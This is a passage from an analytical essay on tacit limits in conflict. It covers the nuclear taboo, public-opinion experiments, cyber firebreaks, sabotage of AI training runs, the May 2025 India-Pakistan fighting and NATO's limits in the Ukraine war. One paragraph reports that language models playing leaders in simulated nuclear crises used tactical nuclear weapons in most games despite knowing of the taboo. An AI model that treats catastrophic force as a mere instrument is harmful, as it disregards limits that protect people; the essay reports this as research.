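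President Eisenhower's administration had meanwhile tried to remove the distinction. In 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued in private that the United States had to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. That October, NSC 162/2, a policy paper, said that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons as available as other munitions. In March 1955, during an earlier crisis over the islands near Taiwan, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet", though he never used one. The campaign is decent evidence for Schelling, since officials would hardly have worked to remove a distinction that nobody felt. But they evidently believed they could remove it, and the record cannot show whether a few more years of effort would have succeeded.

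### Focal point, taboo or calculation

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Schelling argues that this is because "none" is a focal point. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes it to a moral taboo. She argues that revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew into a shared belief that nuclear weapons are illegitimate, and that leaders either came to hold that belief or feared a public that did. A third explanation is that leaders abstained because they feared retaliation or because conventional weapons were enough.

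Calculation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but it explains less well why neither used nuclear weapons against countries that could not retaliate with them, as in the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Defenders of this explanation answer that a nuclear power would still worry about making later use by others more likely. This answer is reasonable, but it concedes much of Schelling's case, because the nuclear power would be worrying about the loss of a shared limit.

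Tannenwald's evidence includes the Korean War. Some of Eisenhower's advisers thought atomic weapons would bring a military advantage there, but she argues that concern about the reaction at home and abroad kept him from using them. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC 68, an influential 1950 policy document, which predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that doubts about its justice would be more common in Western Europe.

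The taboo and focal-point explanations differ most in what they imply would follow a first use. A moral rule can survive a violation, as the rule against murder does, and the horror might even reinforce it. A focal point depends on what each side expects of the other, and a first use would change those expectations. The nearest precedent is gas, which counts somewhat against Schelling's pessimism. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia, and Britain and Germany still abstained from gas warfare a few years later. However, Italy had not used it against either of them, and a nuclear strike would attract far more attention.

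### What Americans say they would accept

In the last fifteen years, political scientists have used survey experiments to test whether the public regards using nuclear weapons as unthinkable. Each respondent reads one randomly assigned version of a story, so a difference in answers between versions must come from the detail that changed or from chance.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran an early survey experiment for *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Americans read that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, and they chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on it that would kill the same number of civilians. When each strike had a 90% chance of success, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges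 them mainly by their military usefulness. The aversion may be stronger than they suggest, because on these figures the typical respondent would give up about 45 percentage points of success before choosing the nuclear weapon. This falls short of a taboo, which should hold whatever the military advantage, but it shows that respondents treated "nuclear" as more than a label.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015 about a scenario resembling Truman's choice in 1945. Iran has attacked an American warship, Congress has declared war, and the president can either continue a ground invasion that will kill about 20,000 more American soldiers or bomb an Iranian city to shock Iran into surrender. Sagan and Valentino restate the main result in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power*. The survey found that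 56% preferred the strike to the invasion when it was nuclear and would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with 67% when a conventional strike would kill the same number.

With deaths held equal, support was 11 points lower for the nuclear strike than for the conventional one. In a third version, the nuclear strike killed 2 million people, and about 48% preferred it. Going from conventional to nuclear therefore reduced support at least as much as multiplying the deaths by twenty. The groups were separate samples, so neither gap is precise, but the comparison suggests that respondents noticed the category at least as readily as the number of dead, and it shows that neither restrained them much.

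*How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) highlights another version, in which the president could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. This would have spared both the soldiers and the city. About 41% accepted the deal, and about 40% still preferred to drop the bomb. Neither a taboo nor a calculation of lives can explain the second group's choice, and Preble thinks many of them wanted revenge.

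Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with added questions about law and ethics, and found that norms against attacking civilians significantly constrained opinion. The dispute is partly about method, because a question that mentions the law may remind people of a rule or introduce them to it.

Replications abroad suggest that the results are not peculiar to Americans. Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill found the same general pattern in Britain, France and Israel. People preferred conventional weapons when other things were equal, accepted nuclear ones that worked better, and became less willing as civilian deaths rose. In an article for the legal website Lawfare, Schwartz describes experiments he ran in the United States and India. Between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the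 strike than when their own government did. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments, an online survey of 2,957 Americans in September and October 2024, about equally divided between Democrats and Republicans. The experiment varied how many American soldiers would die in the ground war in Iran. About 70% of all choices were to continue the ground war. When the story did not mention American deaths, about one person in seven chose the nuclear strike, whether it would kill 100,000 Iranians or 2 million. When the ground war would kill 40,000 soldiers, 50% chose the smaller strike and 36% the larger.

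Respondents then chose again with both strikes on the list. Among those who had seen only the larger strike, which killed 2 million, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. In this group, 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike, which one of them described as "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had seen the smaller strike first, adding the larger one hardly changed total support, which went from 31.6% to 32.2%.

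This result bears on Schelling's claim that "some" offers no place to stop. People comparing conventional war with nuclear war could see a difference in kind. When they had two sizes of nuclear strike to compare, some began to think in terms of degree, and the smaller strike seemed moderate. An adviser could use this effect deliberately to encourage a president to cross the nuclear line, or produce it unintentionally by preparing the usual range of options.

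*Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025), also by Sagan and Valentino, tested arguments for and against using nuclear weapons by setting them against each other. According to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford security research centre that Sagan co-directs, counter-arguments cancelled the effect of most messages. The exception was the warning that American use would set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. This warning lowered support for nuclear use even after respondents had read the other side, while moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects. The most effective argument was therefore close to Schelling's own reason for keeping the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

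None of these surveys tests the focal point directly. They ask people what they would do to an enemy that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, not how they expect an enemy to interpret a nuclear attack. A leader might feel no revulsion at using nuclear weapons and still hold back because they expect the enemy to see the first nuclear explosion as the end of all limits.

### Cyber attacks with matched damage

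Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider put respondents in the position of the victim, which is the better way to look for a threshold. In an experiment published in 2019, Americans read about a cyber, air or nuclear attack on the United States and said what retaliation they would support. The severity of the attack also varied, so the researchers could compare attacks that used different means but killed the same number of people or cost the same amount of money.

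Nuclear, conventional and cyber attacks produced different answers, so damage was not all that mattered. In their summary for the political science site Good Authority, Kreps and Schneider report that Americans were less willing to use military force in response to a cyber attack than to a physical attack with comparable results. They call such a gap between categories a firebreak, after the strips of cleared land that stop forest fires from spreading.

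Nobody has explained the gap well. *Responding to Uncertainty*, an article about how the secrecy of an attack affects support for retaliation, points out that cyber terrorism and conventional terrorism provoke similar psychological reactions, and that people's concern about cyber security is generally low and slow to change. Respondents may have found it hard to believe that a cyber attack had killed so many people. If so, the gap could close after a real cyber attack killed people.

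Damage still matters a good deal. Leal and Musgrave's survey experiment, described in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), found that Americans wanted harsher retaliation for a cyber attack as the harm grew, though not in proportion. Billions of dollars in losses drew about the same response as several deaths. The type of target, whether a business, a hospital or the armed forces, mattered less. Kreps and Das found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that American deaths in a cyber attack sharply raised support for retaliatory air strikes. The firebreak is therefore likely to be widest for cyber attacks that kill nobody.

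All this evidence comes from members of the public, who do not decide on retaliation. They answer in minutes, without intelligence reports or allies to consult, and face no consequences for their answers. Their views matter mainly because leaders may fear public opinion.

### How players and governments have chosen

War games put people in a position closer to a leader's. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation*, conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer leaders an "offramp", a way to respond to a provocation without using military force. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, describes a series of war games and survey experiments that also indicate that cyber operations may moderate international crises.

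Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a game with 580 players in which cyber attacks could threaten the systems that control nuclear weapons. Players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Players who had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear systems and trusted it too much were a greater danger, because they became more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. A mild cyber attack may therefore encourage a much larger attack.

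Language models have played such games too, with far less restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models acted as leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and 95% of the games included tactical (limited-scale) nuclear use. In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated nuclear weapons as instruments. They had presumably been trained on a lot of text about the nuclear taboo, so a player can evidently have a description of a limit available and still not observe it. The games are weak evidence of how human leaders would behave.

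In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off, saying that they would have killed about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States carried out a cyber attack on Iran instead, according to press reports cited in the Atlantic Council brief by Jensen and Valeriano. An Iranian minister said that American cyber attacks had not succeeded, and Iran made no visible military reply to this one. His denial resembles the German army's refusal to confirm Soviet gas attacks in 1941, since a government that reports no damage has nothing to avenge. But the cyber attack also killed nobody, so the episode cannot show whether Iran held back because the attack was a cyber attack or because nobody died.

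Israel crossed the line in the other direction, from cyber to conventional attack, a month earlier. During a weekend of rocket fire from Gaza, it said it had stopped a cyber attack by Hamas, and then bombed the building where it said the hackers worked. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the bombing did not change the kind of conflict they were in.

The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises* warns against relying on the calming effect of cyber operations, because no two nuclear-armed equals have yet used them against each other in a military crisis. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis suggest in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber operations may release pressure when relations are fairly calm but may destabilise an acute crisis.

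### The doctrine of scale and effects

Official doctrine tends to classify attacks by their effects rather than by the type of weapon. In 1986 the International Court of Justice used the "scale and effects" of an operation to distinguish an armed attack from a mere border incident. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study by a group of legal experts, applies the same test to cyber operations. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, set out the American position in 2012, saying that a cyber attack is a use of force if it does the kind of physical damage that a bomb would do. His examples included causing a nuclear plant to melt down and opening a dam above a populated area.

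The doctrine is meant to prevent an attacker from using code to flood a valley and expecting a milder reply than if it had used explosives, as it could if governments treated every cyber attack as minor. But the two sides may apply different tests. Farrell and Glaser (2018) point out that American strategy plans to combine cyber and physical operations, and that it is unclear whether the doctrine takes account of salient lines as well as effects. Suppose that malware cuts the power to a port for a week, and the victim bombs a power station that serves a port of similar size. Judged by effects, the victim has replied in kind, but the original attacker may see the first bomb of the conflict. The victim would then have escalated inadvertently while believing its reply was proportionate.

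NATO has declared that a cyber attack on a member can trigger Article 5, its collective defence clause, but it has left its own threshold vague. The European Leadership Network sees no sign of serious discussion within the alliance about how severe such an attack would have to be. This vagueness may deter attackers who fear misjudging the threshold, but it also means that cautious attackers who want to stay below it don't know where it is.

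### Sabotage of an AI training run

Developers build an advanced AI model in a training run, in which thousands of chips may work together for weeks or months. A rival could try to spoil the run through the developer's computers without harming the building, the chips or the staff. Some proposals for AI rank this kind of sabotage below bombing, and the evidence on cyber attacks gives that ranking some support, because many people distinguish between physical and non-physical attacks. The support is weaker if the sabotage also destroys equipment, and perhaps if the loss is very large, given how Leal and Musgrave's respondents reacted to losses in the billions.

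However, the victim can read the saboteur's choice as restraint only if it knows that an attack took place. Large training runs often break down for ordinary reasons. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, or nearly eight a day, during 54 days of training one of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips. It traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

Bayes' rule shows how a victim can draw different conclusions from the same evidence in peacetime and in a crisis. Suppose engineers find an oddity that is 50 times as likely after sabotage as after a fault. If they initially thought that one failure in a thousand was sabotage, the oddity raises the probability to only about 5%, and they will probably replace a part and carry on. If a crisis had already led them to put the probability at 10%, the same oddity raises it to about 85%. Engineers may therefore miss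 real sabotage in quiet times and mistake a faulty chip for an enemy attack when tension is high.

People sometimes mistake accidents for cyber attacks. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a supposed major cyber attack on a Florida water plant that turned out to be an employee's error.

Stuxnet is the best-known case of sabotage that was mistaken for an equipment fault. American and Israeli agencies reportedly built this malicious code, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Security researchers outside the plant identified the code in 2010. Until then, Iran could not have recognised the attackers' restraint in using code instead of bombs. Afterwards, Iran made no open military response, and American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers over attacks on American banks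 between 2011 and 2013. If those attacks were a response to Stuxnet, as many analysts believe, Iran kept its response in the cyber category.

A victim who is sure of sabotage may still not know who did it. Several states and criminal groups could have a motive, and an intruder can imitate another's methods. Kreps and Das found that support for a range of responses rose when both American parties agreed on who was responsible, so doubt about the culprit may restrain the victim for a time. The same doubt may also lead to retaliation against the wrong country. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) warns that a government could mistake espionage in its nuclear systems for an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) adds that a state that finds an intruder collecting intelligence may think an attack is coming and strike first. An AI developer would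 face the same ambiguity, because access that lets a spy copy a model may also let a saboteur damage it.

The saboteur could remove the doubt by admitting the attack and explaining its limits. But a believable admission might reveal how the saboteur got in, and it would give the victim a culprit to punish. A state that chose sabotage for its deniability has little reason to admit it.

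## India's declared limits in May 2025 and how Pakistan read them

India took the opposite course in May 2025, attacking openly and immediately saying what it had spared. Shortly after 1 am on 7 May, its forces hit nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. By 1:44 am, about 15 minutes after the strikes ended, India's Ministry of Defence had published a short release, *Operation Sindoor* (2025). In it, the ministry called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said India had not targeted any Pakistani military facility.

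India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, then fought for four days. The fullest early reconstruction is the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), in which the political scientist Christopher Clary separates evidence from claims. He estimates that fewer than 200 people died, more than 50 of them in firing near the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir.

### What India announced

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. A militant group claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India regards the group as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, which is based in Pakistan. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and proposed a neutral investigation. India refused, saying Pakistan had obstructed inquiries into earlier attacks.

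Schelling thought that a proposal from one side could be enough to coordinate both, and India proposed its limits through several channels. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, its director of military operations, had a hotline to his Pakistani counterpart. According to The Tribune's *Crippling strikes on Pak airbases, defences forced it to beg for truce*, Ghai called him at about 1:30 am, said that India had struck nine terrorist camps, and asked whether he wished to discuss anything. The Pakistani general told Ghai to wait for the military response. Meanwhile, Deccan Herald's *Operation Sindoor* reported that India's national security adviser had told Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, that India had hit no "civilian, economic or military targets".

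The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, later described the offer more bluntly. Kashmir Life's *India Warned Pakistan Before Operation Sindoor, Says MEA Jaishankar* quotes him as saying that Pakistan's military had "an option of standing out and not interfering". He seemed to say that the message was sent before the strikes, and the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi accused the government of having informed the enemy. Announcing a limit can evidently draw criticism at home. But if Ghai's timing is right, the offer probably reached Pakistan's commanders too late to affect what their pilots did that night.

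India also set a red line, though less clearly. In *Pakistan's Bid to Escalate Negated* (2025), India's Press Information Bureau said the government had warned on 7 May that any attack on Indian military targets would bring "a suitable response". The transcript of that day's briefing, which the Embassy of India in Hanoi published as *Press Briefing by India's Foreign Secretary* (2025), has only a looser warning about "Pakistani misadventures".

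### A limit that Pakistan could check

Pakistan knew whether its military facilities had been bombed, so it could check India's claim that they had not. Its National Security Committee met on 7 May and listed its grievances in a statement from Pakistan's Press Information Department (2025). The list includes mosques, a hydropower project and the danger to passing airliners, but no military base, so the two governments' accounts agreed on this point.

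Keeping the limit also put Indian aircraft at greater risk. An air force that expects resistance usually attacks the enemy's air defences first, but India left Pakistan's alone. Pakistan said it shot down five Indian aircraft and later raised its claim to six. Clary finds evidence for up to four losses and thinks India's exclusive focus on militant targets may have contributed to them. India's chief of defence staff conceded at the end of May that India had lost aircraft but did not say how many. In June an Indian defence attaché told a seminar in Jakarta that the losses happened because political leaders had ruled out strikes on military sites and air defences. His embassy said the press had quoted him out of context.

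India left Pakistan's air defences intact on the first night, which a state opening a large air war would be unlikely to do. By Bayes' rule, this restraint gave Pakistan good reason to conclude that India wanted a limited operation. Pakistan retaliated anyway, which suggests that it objected to something other than the operation's scale.

### Terrorists, civilians and the border

India divided possible targets into military, civilian and terrorist. In a briefing on 8 May, which the Consulate General of India in Hong Kong posted as *Foreign Secretary's Statement* (2025), Vikram Misri described the targets as "non-civilian, non-military" and confined to terrorist camps. Pakistan recognised only the first two groups. It denied that there were any terrorist camps on its territory, called the ones India named "imaginary", and pointed out that foreign journalists had visited some of the sites the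 day before. For anyone who accepts that there were no camps, India's assurance that the targets were not military implies that they were civilian.

The governments also disagreed about who had been killed. Pakistan's foreign minister told ambassadors that 26 people had died, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of the Deputy Prime Minister/Foreign Minister's Briefing to the Islamabad-based Ambassadors* (2025). Pakistan's armed forces later raised the figure to 40 civilians, 15 of them children. India claimed to have killed more than 100 terrorists and acknowledged no harm to civilians. Misri asked why supposed civilians were receiving state funerals under the Pakistani flag. Clary doubts that many militants were present, because Pakistan had expected an attack and had worked to reduce the number of people at likely targets. No outside investigator has established who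 the dead were.

Pakistan also complained about where India had struck, and on this point it had understood India correctly. Five of the nine sites were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, which India claims as its own. The other four were in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province and the heartland of its army. Two of these, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deeper in Punjab than India had struck since the 1971 war. Both towns had long-standing links to anti-Indian militant groups, but observers had widely assumed India would consider them too sensitive to attack. Clary reads India's choice of these towns as a deliberate signal that distance no longer gave protection.

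India had therefore intentionally crossed one line while keeping to another, and its announcement covered only the one it had kept. Pakistan's government responded to the one India had crossed, declaring the strikes "acts of war" and authorising its forces to reply. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, which draws on interviews with 30 former officials, officers and experts from both countries, finds that the two sides still disagree about when the crisis began. Indians generally date it from Pahalgam, which makes the strikes a reply. Pakistanis date it from the strikes, which Pakistan saw as escalation whatever India intended.

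### Whose turn it was

The disagreement recurred at each later step. In the table, the last column follows Clary's Stimson Center paper.

| Step | India's description | Pakistan's description | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on nine sites, 7 May | Terrorist infrastructure only | Civilian areas and mosques; an act of war | Both sides confirm the strikes but dispute who died |
| Air battle, 7 May | No comment on losses at the time | Self-defence; five, later six, Indian aircraft lost | Signs of up to four Indian losses |
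| Drones over India, night of 7–8 May | Pakistani attack on military targets in 15 places | Denied making any such attack | Videos of Indian air defences firing, and later debris |
| Indian drones over Pakistan, 8 May | A reply against air defences, "in the same domain with same intensity" | Fresh aggression | Videos and debris; Pakistan acknowledged four injured soldiers |
| Strikes on air bases, night of 9–10 May | A reply to repeated drone attacks | An attack that forced Pakistan to retaliate | Satellite images of damage at most of the Pakistani bases India named, but no clear damage at Indian ones |

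India had promised to spare military targets as long as Pakistan did the same. By India's account, Pakistan's first drone attack released it from that promise. But Pakistan's armed forces had told the public that there had been no drones, so the public did not see India's attack of 8 May as a response. A military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who believed India's version could doubt that the reply was equal, because Pakistan's drones had flown mostly at smaller cities and India's had reached Karachi and Lahore, the country's two largest.

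The attacks on radars were also ambiguous. They were small, and India presented them as proportionate, but each radar destroyed would make a bigger air attack easier. A Pakistani commander could reasonably see them as preparation for one. The bigger attack came on the night of 9 May, when India struck eleven military sites, most of them air bases. An Indian air marshal said afterwards that it was time for a "strike where it would hurt".

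Each government described its own attacks that night as a response. Indian defences apparently shot down a Pakistani ballistic missile shortly after midnight, before the first Indian strikes on the bases, but the sequence remains uncertain. Clary thinks neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to respond.

One of the bases, Nur Khan, is close enough to Islamabad for the explosions to wake people in the capital. Pakistan's foreign minister told Reuters, in an interview that BusinessWorld carried, "That left us with no option but to retaliate." The base is also a little over a kilometre from the offices of the division that plans for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Retired Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not aimed at anything nuclear, though one said the location was "in a sense a message" about how far India could reach. Officials in Islamabad might have seen the strike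 as a rehearsal for destroying the nuclear command.

McClafferty considers this the most serious risk of inadvertent escalation in a conflict that both governments otherwise escalated on purpose. On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal, and a few hours later the defence minister denied that anyone had scheduled one. According to some press accounts, the strike on Nur Khan alarmed Washington into mediating, but Vice President J. D. Vance had already telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, several hours before the strike to warn of a dramatic escalation.

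### Did the announcement shorten the fighting?

The case that it did rests mainly on how the conflict ended. India had said from the first day that it would stop if Pakistan did not respond, and it repeated the offer on the morning of 10 May, after its attack on the air bases. Rubio was then on the phone with both governments. Clary suggests that Rubio may have presented a ceasefire to Pakistan as an Indian proposal, which he could do honestly because it matched India's public statements. Pakistan's director of military operations had already tried the hotline that morning without reaching Ghai. The two men spoke early in the afternoon and agreed at 3:30 pm, Indian time, to cease fire from 5 pm.

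By then, though, the original limit no longer existed, because India had spent three days attacking military targets. The two sides settled on an end to all strikes, which did not require them to agree about who was a terrorist. India's standing offer made this easier to reach, but so did American pressure, the damage to Pakistan's air bases, and Pakistan's belief that it had hit back. Many Indians give most of the credit to military superiority, while Pakistani analysts give it to American diplomacy.

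The evidence that India's limit slowed the earlier escalation is weaker. Both sides seem to have chosen their weapons carefully during the two nights of drones before the heavy attacks. But Pakistan's first drones may have been small because they were mainly meant to find India's air defences, and fear of nuclear war gave both governments reason to be cautious regardless of India's announcement. Clary thinks the conflict could have ended on 7 May, after India had hit its targets and Pakistan had shot down some aircraft. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that this was not enough to deter the next attack. India's target list could not reassure them, because India meant the strikes to show that it could attack again.

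The announcement probably helped to stop the fighting once both governments wanted to stop, but did little to make them want to stop sooner. It also gave foreign governments that heard India's account within hours less reason to treat India as the aggressor, so it may have been worth making even if India expected Pakistan to reject it.

### Lines that both sides already use

An attacker that announces a limit alone can say which targets it has spared, but it cannot make the enemy accept its description of those it hit. It does better to use a distinction that the enemy already uses. "Terrorist infrastructure" was not such a distinction, because India alone decided which buildings counted.

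Earlier crises hint that Pakistan might not have retaliated if India had confined its strikes to Kashmir. In 2016 India sent soldiers on a raid across the Line of Control, and Pakistan denied that it had happened and did not openly retaliate. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a site at Balakot, outside Kashmir, in what India called a "non-military" action, and Pakistan sent its own aircraft the next day. *Pakistan Strongly Condemns India's Blatant Aggression*, a statement by Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the 2025 strikes, lists the targets across the international border separately from those across the Line of Control, but it condemns the strikes on both. The 2016 raid was also much smaller and easier to deny than the 2025 strikes, so these three cases cannot establish that strikes confined to Kashmir would have gone unanswered.

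India and Pakistan did observe a better-defined limit. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the sites every January, so neither has to guess how the other classifies a building. Some of McClafferty's interviewees believe the agreement kept the fighting away from nuclear sites, though perhaps neither government wanted to attack one anyway. The agreement does not cover air bases such as Nur Khan, even when they are close to the nuclear command.

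Three other limits held without an announcement or a treaty. Ground troops did not exchange fire along the border south of Kashmir, the two navies stayed out of the fighting, and there is no evidence that either side's crewed aircraft entered the other's airspace. All three limits are differences in kind, as Schelling's theory would predict. Clary's simpler explanation for the third is that each air force feared the other's missiles.

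Two days after the ceasefire, Modi said that India would in future not distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. India's limit on the night of 7 May had depended on that distinction, so Pakistan's commanders will have less reason to expect the same restraint in the next crisis.

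## NATO territory and arms supply in the war in Ukraine

Schelling thought American help for the French in Indochina in the early 1950s was convincingly limited because it consisted of material, not people. He wrote that the United States could also have joined the war in the air, and others could have recognised that it was confining itself to the air. But if it had sent a few soldiers, it could not have shown that no more would follow.

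In 1954 the United States also sent about 200 air force mechanics, and American civilians working for an airline that the CIA secretly owned flew supplies to the besieged French at Dien Bien Phu. Two of the civilians died when anti-aircraft fire hit their plane. China and the Soviet Union did not treat this as American entry into the war, so some people could evidently be sent without breaking the limit, as long as they were not openly fighting.

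A similar distinction has limited the war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. NATO states have sent weapons, money and intelligence but have not openly sent combat troops. Russia has bombed those weapons inside Ukraine but has not openly attacked the hubs in Poland and Romania that they pass through. Fix and Kimmage, in *What If the War in Ukraine Spins Out of Control?*, call such tacit limits "invisible rules".

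The second limit follows a national border. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a passage in which Schelling called national boundaries "unique entities" and said they are doubly distinctive where they follow a river.

### How well the border has held

On 12 March 2022 Russia's deputy foreign minister said that convoys carrying Western arms to Ukraine were legitimate targets. The next day Russian missiles killed at least 35 people at a Ukrainian training base at Yavoriv, within about 15 miles of Poland. Russia did not attack the main Polish hub for Western arms, an airport near Rzeszów, although it was in easy range of the same missiles.

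Russia has been less restrained in secret. Carson noted in *The Missing Escalation in Ukraine* (2023) that Russia did not try to sabotage the flow of supplies through Poland until a year into the war. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a railway line between Warsaw and Lublin that carries aid to Ukraine. The Polish government blamed two Ukrainians working for Russian intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. The limit Russia has observed therefore applies to open attacks and not to attacks it can deny.

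Drones and missiles that cross the border by themselves are harder to interpret, and some are not Russian. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, but NATO concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) describes a drone that entered Estonia during a large Ukrainian attack on western Russia.

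Other incidents are clearly Russian, and they have become more serious. In September 2025, 19 Russian drones entered Poland (Nowakowsky 2026, *Polish military chief urges NATO allies to bolster air defenses*). NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and Poland invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which members consult when one of them feels threatened. In July 2026 a Russian cruise missile landed in eastern Poland. By September Russia was attacking the crossings on Ukraine's side of the border to cut deliveries, and there were four incidents on the Polish border in a week. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, predicted that Russia would hit a NATO country and call it an accident, so that the allies would see no reason to respond (Ciobanu 2026, *Poland warns Russia is planning drone or rocket strikes on NATO territory*).

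Three Russian cruise missiles came down in Poland on 20 November 2026, during a mass attack on Ukraine, causing no casualties. Meduza's *All three ‘flying objects’ that fell in Poland* (2026) reports that Polish prosecutors identified debris from the same type of missile at all three sites, although the defence minister had first described one of the objects as a drone. One missile fell at Rudnik nad Sanem, about 35 km from an exercise in which 6,000 troops from nine countries were preparing for a possible deployment to Ukraine after a ceasefire. Several defence ministers were visiting or on their way. Tusk and the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, both called the incursion deliberate, according to NV's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks* (2026). Russian officials had still not commented two days later, according to Dave DeCamp's *Polish Prosecutors Say Three Russian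 Kh-101 Cruise Missiles Fell in Poland* (2026).

The distance from the exercise does not prove that the attack was deliberate. Suppose that stray missiles are equally likely to land anywhere in the two Polish provinces closest to the fighting, which cover about 43,000 square kilometres. A circle with a radius of 35 km covers about 3,850 square kilometres, so each missile had roughly a 9% chance of landing that close to the exercise. The chance that at least one of three would is 1 − 0.91³, or about 25%. By Bayes' rule, an observer who thought a deliberate attack was 20% likely should then raise that probability to at most 50%. The real evidence is probably stronger than this estimate implies, because most strays should land nearer the border than Rudnik and because the ministers' visit lasted only a day.

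Like the German army when it received reports of Soviet gas in 1941, NATO's governments have mostly declined to treat an ambiguous breach as the end of the limit. Poland did not invoke Article 4 over the three missiles, though NATO held an emergency meeting. *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that a few nights later the Polish military authorised shooting down a Russian drone, then held fire when it turned east. In early December the allies had not agreed on a proposal to intercept missiles over Ukraine before they reached Poland. ABC News' *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones* (2026) quotes Estonia's foreign minister, who wanted clear red lines because "Russia is pushing and pushing".

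The limit on open attacks on NATO territory is zero, and it had held as of early December 2026. Some stray missiles are tolerated, but nobody knows how many would be too many. The Institute for the Study of War fears that each incursion without a joint response raises that number. Russia may be exploiting this, or its missiles may simply stray more often now that it attacks so close to the border. Russia denies planning to attack the alliance.

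### Rocket artillery, tanks, jets and missiles

NATO's governments also expanded their arms supply gradually. They had decided to send weapons but not troops, and there was no obvious limit on which weapons to send. They set limits anyway, then abandoned them one by one. The table shows the main steps. The last column lists the Russian responses that followed, though Russia might have taken some of those actions anyway.

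| Step | Russian warning | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|
| HIMARS rocket artillery, June 2022 | Putin said Russia would strike targets it had so far spared if Ukraine received longer-range missiles | Kept its attacks inside Ukraine; in July, announced wider territorial aims |
| German and American tanks, January 2023 | Russia's ambassador in Berlin called the decision "extremely dangerous" | Fired dozens of missiles at Ukraine the next day, as it had on many other days |
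| F-16 fighters, promised in 2023 and delivered from mid-2024 | The foreign minister said Russia would regard them as a nuclear threat because they can carry nuclear bombs | Attacked air bases in Ukraine |
| American weapons fired a short way into Russia, from May 2024 | Putin spoke of "serious consequences" and of Europe's small, crowded countries | Signed a defence treaty with North Korea in June, partly for other reasons |
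| Long-range missiles fired deep into Russia, from November 2024 | Putin said this would mean that NATO countries were at war with Russia | Loosened its published nuclear doctrine; fired a new type of ballistic missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro |

The steps in arms supply differed mainly in the range and power of the weapons. HIMARS rockets reached about 50 miles and forced Russia to move its ammunition depots back from the front. The next missile under discussion, ATACMS, could reach almost 200 miles. Brookings' *No time for timidity in Ukraine*, from January 2023, noted that the United States was still refusing to send ATACMS and that Russia's threats were vague. The United States supplied a shorter-range version in October 2023 and the longer-range one in spring 2024.

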